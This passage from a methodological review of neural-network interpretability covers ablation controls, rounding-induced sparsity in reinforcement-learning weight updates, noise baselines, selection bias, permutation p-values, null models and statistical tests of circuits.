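| 5 | Score the units on two halves of the data | A ranking that is mostly noise | That the scores measure importance |
| 6 | Choose the units on one dataset and test them on another | Lucky selection | That the result holds for other kinds of input |
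| 7 | Remove many random sets with the same number, layers and types of unit | Damage that any similar removal would do | That the units serve this behaviour in particular |
| 8 | Replace the activations in several ways | Damage that comes from the replacement value | That the units work alone |
| 9 | Remove the units together as well as singly | Redundancy and interactions | That the units are enough for the task |
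| 10 | Keep the units and remove everything else | A supporting part mistaken for the whole mechanism | That the intact network uses only this set |
| 11 | Measure the damage to other tasks | Units that everything depends on | That no other set could do the task |
| 12 | Compare the network with smaller or rival ones at equal performance | A wasteful solution described as efficient | That no better solution exists |

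The first two checks take little time. To test the code, a researcher can replace a unit's activation with its own value, which should leave the output exactly the same, and confirm that ablating one unit doesn't change the others in its layer. To test the measure, the researcher only needs to check whether the intact model's loss is already close to zero.

### Rounding and sparse updates

Low numerical precision can make a process that affects almost every weight look sparse. The clearest example comes from weight changes during training, which are not importance scores, though researchers drew a similar conclusion from them.

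Reinforcement learning improves a language model by letting it generate answers and rewarding the good ones. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training and found that only 5–30% of the weights had changed, and concluded that reinforcement learning updates a small subnetwork. Fine-tuning on answers written in advance changed 85–94% of the weights. When the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning on only that subnetwork, with all other weights frozen, one model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% after full training.

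All these models stored their weights in bfloat16. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a change to a weight $w$ alters the stored value only if it exceeds about $|w|/256$. For a weight of 0.02, this threshold is about 0.00008. A typical training step at their learning rate moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it would take about 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored value. In their experiments, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value.

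Training software often keeps a master copy of the weights in 32-bit numbers and rounds it to a shorter format to run the model. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of a 30-billion-parameter model in four formats.

| Number format | Weights that changed between versions |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| FP16 (16-bit, with finer steps than bfloat16) | 2.43% |
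| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 0.07% |

These figures are for single updates, so they can't be compared directly with the 5–30% for a whole training run. But *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that the same training with 32-bit weights produced equally good models with no sparsity in their updates.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, reply that precision alone cannot explain the pattern. Small changes add up in a 32-bit master copy, so a weight that keeps moving in one direction eventually crosses the threshold. They compared five models that started from the same weights but were trained on different data with different algorithms. In the block they examined, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55–60% of their union, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. The changes also fell in visible bands of rows and columns. In their account,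 training makes larger changes in particular regions of a model, and rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity, as this account predicts.

The overlap shows that the changes are not randomly placed, but random placement is a weak control here. The rounding threshold is proportional to a weight's size, so small weights change more readily. Because all five runs started with the same small weights, this alone would produce some overlap. Comparing only weights of similar size would show how much of the overlap size does not explain.

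A sparsity claim also depends on the cut-off for counting a weight as changed. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight that grew by 9%, from 0.0001 to 0.000109, would count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues used a cut-off relative to each weight's size and found that 8–64% of the weights had changed in a newer set of models.

The sparsity is still useful to engineers. Miahi and Belilovsky sent only the bfloat16 values that had changed, which cut the data transferred between machines by a factor of more than 100. An update can therefore be described compactly in bfloat16, but this does not show that the model learned by adjusting only a small part of itself.

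### Concentration in pure noise

Suppose no unit in a network matters and every score is drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. Researchers usually take absolute values or squares before measuring concentration, and either step makes these random scores look uneven.

| Pure-noise scores | Gini coefficient | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 5% | Participation ratio per 1,000 units |
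|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 0.41 | 3.6% | 15% | 637 |
| Squares | 0.64 | 8.4% | 28% | 333 |

For a large network, the Gini coefficient is exactly $\sqrt2 - 1$ (about 0.41) before squaring and $2/\pi$ (about 0.64) after. Squaring adds no information, so a reader needs to know which version a study used.

Noise also makes equally important units look unequal. If every unit has true importance $\mu$, and the measurement error has a standard deviation $\sigma$ well below $\mu$, then

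$$G \approx \frac{\sigma}{\mu\sqrt{\pi}} .$$

An error a third as large as the importance gives a coefficient of 0.19.

Real measurement noise may have longer tails than a normal distribution, which would raise all these figures. A safer baseline is the same analysis run on an untrained network. *Calibrated concept profiles*, which measures how a code model's neurons respond to elements of Python, uses a network with random weights for this. It counts a response as concentrated only if the share in the top 5% of neurons exceeds the untrained network's by more than three noise units. The noise unit is based on how much the result changes with a second set of prompts.

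The paper also runs two control tests that should show no effect. One shuffles the labels that mark which prompts use the Python element in its normal role, and the other compares two halves of the same set of prompts. A response counts as real only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of these control results. Nineteen of the 188 Python elements failed this check.

Passing the baseline shows only that the scores are more uneven than chance would produce. The distilled models that Mishra studied had Gini coefficients of 0.987 and 0.997, far above any value in the table, but a saturated loss had inflated these values.

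### Reliable scores can still be wrong

Splitting the data in half tests whether a ranking would come out the same on new examples. If the two halves' scores have a correlation of $r$, scores from all the data should have a correlation of about

$$\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

with those from a new dataset of the same size. Mishra's single neurons had a correlation of 0.059 between halves, which implies only 0.11 for the full data. For groups of 100 neurons, the figures are 0.781 and 0.88. (Mishra reported rank correlations, so the formula is approximate here.)

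A method can be highly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. In *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) simulated recordings of brain activity and trained networks to recover four settings of the simulation from seven summary features of the signal. A learned gate multiplied each feature by a weight between 0 and 1, so a feature's size after gating would be a natural measure of its importance.

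To check this, they removed one feature at a time, retrained the network without gates and measured the drop in $R^2$, the share of variation in the true settings that the network's estimates explain. They tried two gates, one that set each weight independently and one that made the seven weights add up to a fixed total. The table gives averages over nine training runs.

| Feature | Drop in $R^2$ when removed | Rank by removal | Rank by independent gate | Rank by competing gate |
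|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The two gates ranked the features in roughly the reverse of the removal ranking, with average rank correlations of −0.61 and −0.56. Yet they agreed with each other (0.64), and the independent gate did not reduce the network's accuracy. Testing whether the gates agreed with each other would have made them look trustworthy.

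The disagreement may arise partly because the two methods measure different things. Retraining shows which features a new network cannot do without, while a gate is part of a network that has all of them. The gated network may really use the dominant frequency even though other features could replace it. That cannot explain why total signal power ranks low, since no other feature could replace it. A more likely reason is that later layers can undo a gate, since halving a feature and doubling the next weight leaves the result unchanged. A feature's gate therefore does not necessarily reflect its importance.

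### Lucky units

Selecting the highest scores from a long list also selects the luckiest errors. If 10,000 units have pure-noise scores with a standard deviation of 1, the top 10 are the top 0.1%. Their average is about

$$\frac{\varphi(3.09)}{0.001} \approx 3.4 ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and 3.09 is the cut-off for the top 0.1%. On new data, the same ten units average zero.

Comparing the selected units with random ones does not rule out a chance result if the comparison uses the same data as the selection. Ten randomly chosen units have an average score near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the ten that ranked highest by luck would average more than ten standard deviations higher even if they had no effect.

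Most real scores contain some signal, so the top units lose only part of their apparent importance when measured again. If two independent sets of scores correlate at 0.25, the top 10 units in the first set would fall from 3.4 standard deviations to about 0.85 in the second. Testing on held-out data, as Huang did for attention heads, measures this smaller effect directly. Li and Subramani selected their circuits on 1,000 examples and tested them on 200 others.

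But held-out examples usually come from the same source as the originals, so a set of heads chosen on one style of prompt can pass this check and still fail on another style.

### Counting random draws

Suppose removing the selected units does damage $T$, and removing the $b$th of $B$ matched random sets does damage $T_b$. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of draws with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1} .$$

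The added ones count the selected set as one more draw, so $p$ can never be zero. Huang's five heads did more damage than any of 1,000 random sets, which gives $p = 1/1001$. With three controls, as in Mishra's test of the dominant head, $p$ cannot fall below 0.25, however large the damage. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 controls.

More draws are needed when a few random sets do enormous damage. Suppose 99 of 100 random sets lower accuracy by 1 point and the other, which includes a vital unit, lowers it by 61. The mean drop is 1.6 points and the standard deviation is 6. If the selected set lowers accuracy by 20 points, its drop is about three standard deviations above the mean, which would imply $p \approx 0.001$ for a normal distribution. Counting draws instead gives $2/101$, or 0.02, which is nearly twenty times as large. With 20 draws, a researcher would miss the rare set 82% of the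 time and conclude that random removals are harmless.

If none of $B$ randomly drawn sets does as much damage as the selected set, the true proportion of sets that would could still be as high as about $3/B$, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is 14% after 20 draws ($3/B$ is less accurate for so few) and 0.3% after 1,000.

Testing many units requires a stricter threshold. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so at a threshold of 0.05 about seven would pass even if none mattered. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00035 here. Reaching a p-value that low takes at least 2,879 draws per head. A less strict correction limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this less strict correction in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* to test features that respond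 to a single word. Deleting such features significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer.

Those features come from sparse autoencoders, and whether they seemed necessary depended on which family of autoencoders produced them. After features from one family were deleted, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time. Deleting features from two other families did lasting damage. A significant result for one set of units therefore may not hold when the same model is divided up another way.

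### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" regions, because they had run many tests without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, takes its title from this experiment and describes a similar one on a BERT model with random weights. They averaged the model's activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a simple classifier on the averages. The classifier predicted better than chance whether a review was positive, although the BERT model had learned nothing. Random weights presumably still preserve some information about which words a sentence contains.

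They recommend running the whole analysis on null models as well as on the trained network. Different null models rule out different explanations:

- Random weights throughout the network show what the architecture and the inputs produce without training.
- Random weights in one block, with the rest left intact, show whether the finding depends on what that block learned.
- Shuffled labels show whether the method would find important units for a meaningless task.
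- A random rotation of a layer's activations keeps all their information but mixes the neurons together, so it shows whether the result depends on individual neurons.
- A partly trained network shows whether the pattern was present before the network learned the task.

The p-value formula applies here too, with $T$ as the quality of the explanation found in the trained network and $T_b$ as its quality in the $b$th null model. Most of these tests take little compute, because a rotation or a partial reinitialisation needs no retraining and 20 null models are enough to reach a p-value of 0.048.

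The null model has to suit the claim. An untrained network has no accuracy to lose, so almost any ablation will damage a trained network more. Random weights are a more useful comparison when the claim is about how concentrated a ranking is, or how often a search finds a small circuit. Méloux and colleagues describe beating a randomised network as a low bar. They are more concerned that several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well, which a comparison with random networks cannot rule out.

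### Testing a set as a circuit

Comparing different replacements helps identify what a set of units contributes. If only zeroing does damage, the units probably supply a constant, or the zeros are disrupting later layers. If zeroing and mean ablation both do damage but values from a closely matched input do not, the units carry something the matched inputs share. If all three do damage, the units may carry information about the particular input, though disruption can also contribute. Li and Subramani repeated their zero ablations using mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

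Researchers must then remove the whole set at once and compare the effect with that of removing control sets of the same size. Qin and colleagues' four critical neurons are an extreme example, because removing any one did almost nothing, but removing all four destroyed the model. Researchers can't test every combination in a large network, so even a set whose joint removal does little harm may have an undiscovered backup elsewhere.

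Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements for a circuit into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit alone should score higher than the full model on about half of the examples. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the remaining network's score on an example should reveal nothing about the full model's score.
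- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge that does nothing. To create such edges, they added random paths to the circuit and removed one edge from each path.

They applied the tests to circuits from earlier research. Two were in transformers built to follow a known program, and the others were in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
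|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Completing a sentence with the right name, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the first two tests means only that the researchers found no significant difference or dependence, so these tests are easier to pass with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their tests would miss a real failure.

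They also ran easier tests against 100 random circuits. To count as sufficient, a circuit had to reproduce the model's behaviour more closely than at least 90% of random circuits, with 95% confidence, which meant beating at least 96 of the 100. Both GPT-2 circuits did so even when the random circuits were 90% as large as the whole model. These circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, although they fail all three ideal tests.

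Removal was harder to interpret. For each of the four circuits in trained transformers, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. But in the two GPT-2 tasks, when the replacement activations came from an altered prompt, replacing every activation in the model did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This did not happen when the replacements were zeros. A possible reason is that replacing everything gives the model one consistent prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes two. Shi and colleagues conclude that removal alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

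### Specificity across tasks

A circuit can pass the removal tests because every task needs it. Li and Subramani measured this by removing the circuits for six tasks in turn. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy lost on task $A$ when task $B$'s circuit is missing, the specificity gap is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B .$$

A gap near zero means that a task suffers about as much from losing another task's circuit as from losing its own.

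They also measured consistency. For each example, they selected the top 10% of units. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of the examples. Reuse is the average share of an example's selected units that belong to this circuit. The table shows the median reuse and the specificity gap for circuits of large components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and circuits of single neurons. EAP-IG and RelP are the two attribution methods.

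| Units | Method | Reuse | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of large components were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLP blocks. Removing an entire block disrupts thousands of neurons, so unrelated tasks unsurprisingly suffer. The other three shared components were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the start of the text, whatever the task.

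The neuron circuits were specific, except the one for name completion, whose removal left accuracy on that task unchanged. The circuits covered little of what the model used on any one example. Reuse of neurons across examples was low but still above chance, since practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 examples if each example selected its 10% of neurons at random.

If removing any of the circuits reduces a task's accuracy to zero, the gap is zero even if one removal disrupts the model far more than another. Measuring the drop in the correct answer's logit as well would reveal such differences. The result also depends on which tasks are compared, because a circuit for easy science questions will look less specific when tested against hard science questions than against addition.

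A circuit can be important without being specific to one task. Li and Subramani point out that models may benefit from reusing the same operations in many tasks. But a researcher who finds a small set of shared units learns little about how few units any one task needs.

### Comparing solutions

A claim about efficiency has to name the resource and compare solutions that perform equally well. The easiest comparison is with a smaller version of the proposed circuit. Shi and colleagues removed the least important edges first and could delete about half of the circuit for choosing a later year, and about 20% of the name circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model. So neither was the smallest circuit that matches the model about as well, even without considering circuits that use other edges.

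The next comparison is with smaller networks trained directly on the task, at several sizes and from several random starts. Suppose 50 of a network's 1,000 neurons are enough to match its full accuracy, and a separately trained network of 100 neurons also matches it. The 50-neuron solution is smaller, but until the other 950 neurons are removed, the first network uses ten times as many neurons as the second. If training a network of 50 neurons directly fails, a larger network may have been needed to find the 50-neuron solution, though not to run it.

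The efficiency ranking of networks can change with the resource being counted. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse transformer has about the same loss as a dense model and uses fewer active neurons, but it stores more neurons. A comparison can show that one network uses a given resource more efficiently than the others tested, but an untested network may still be better.
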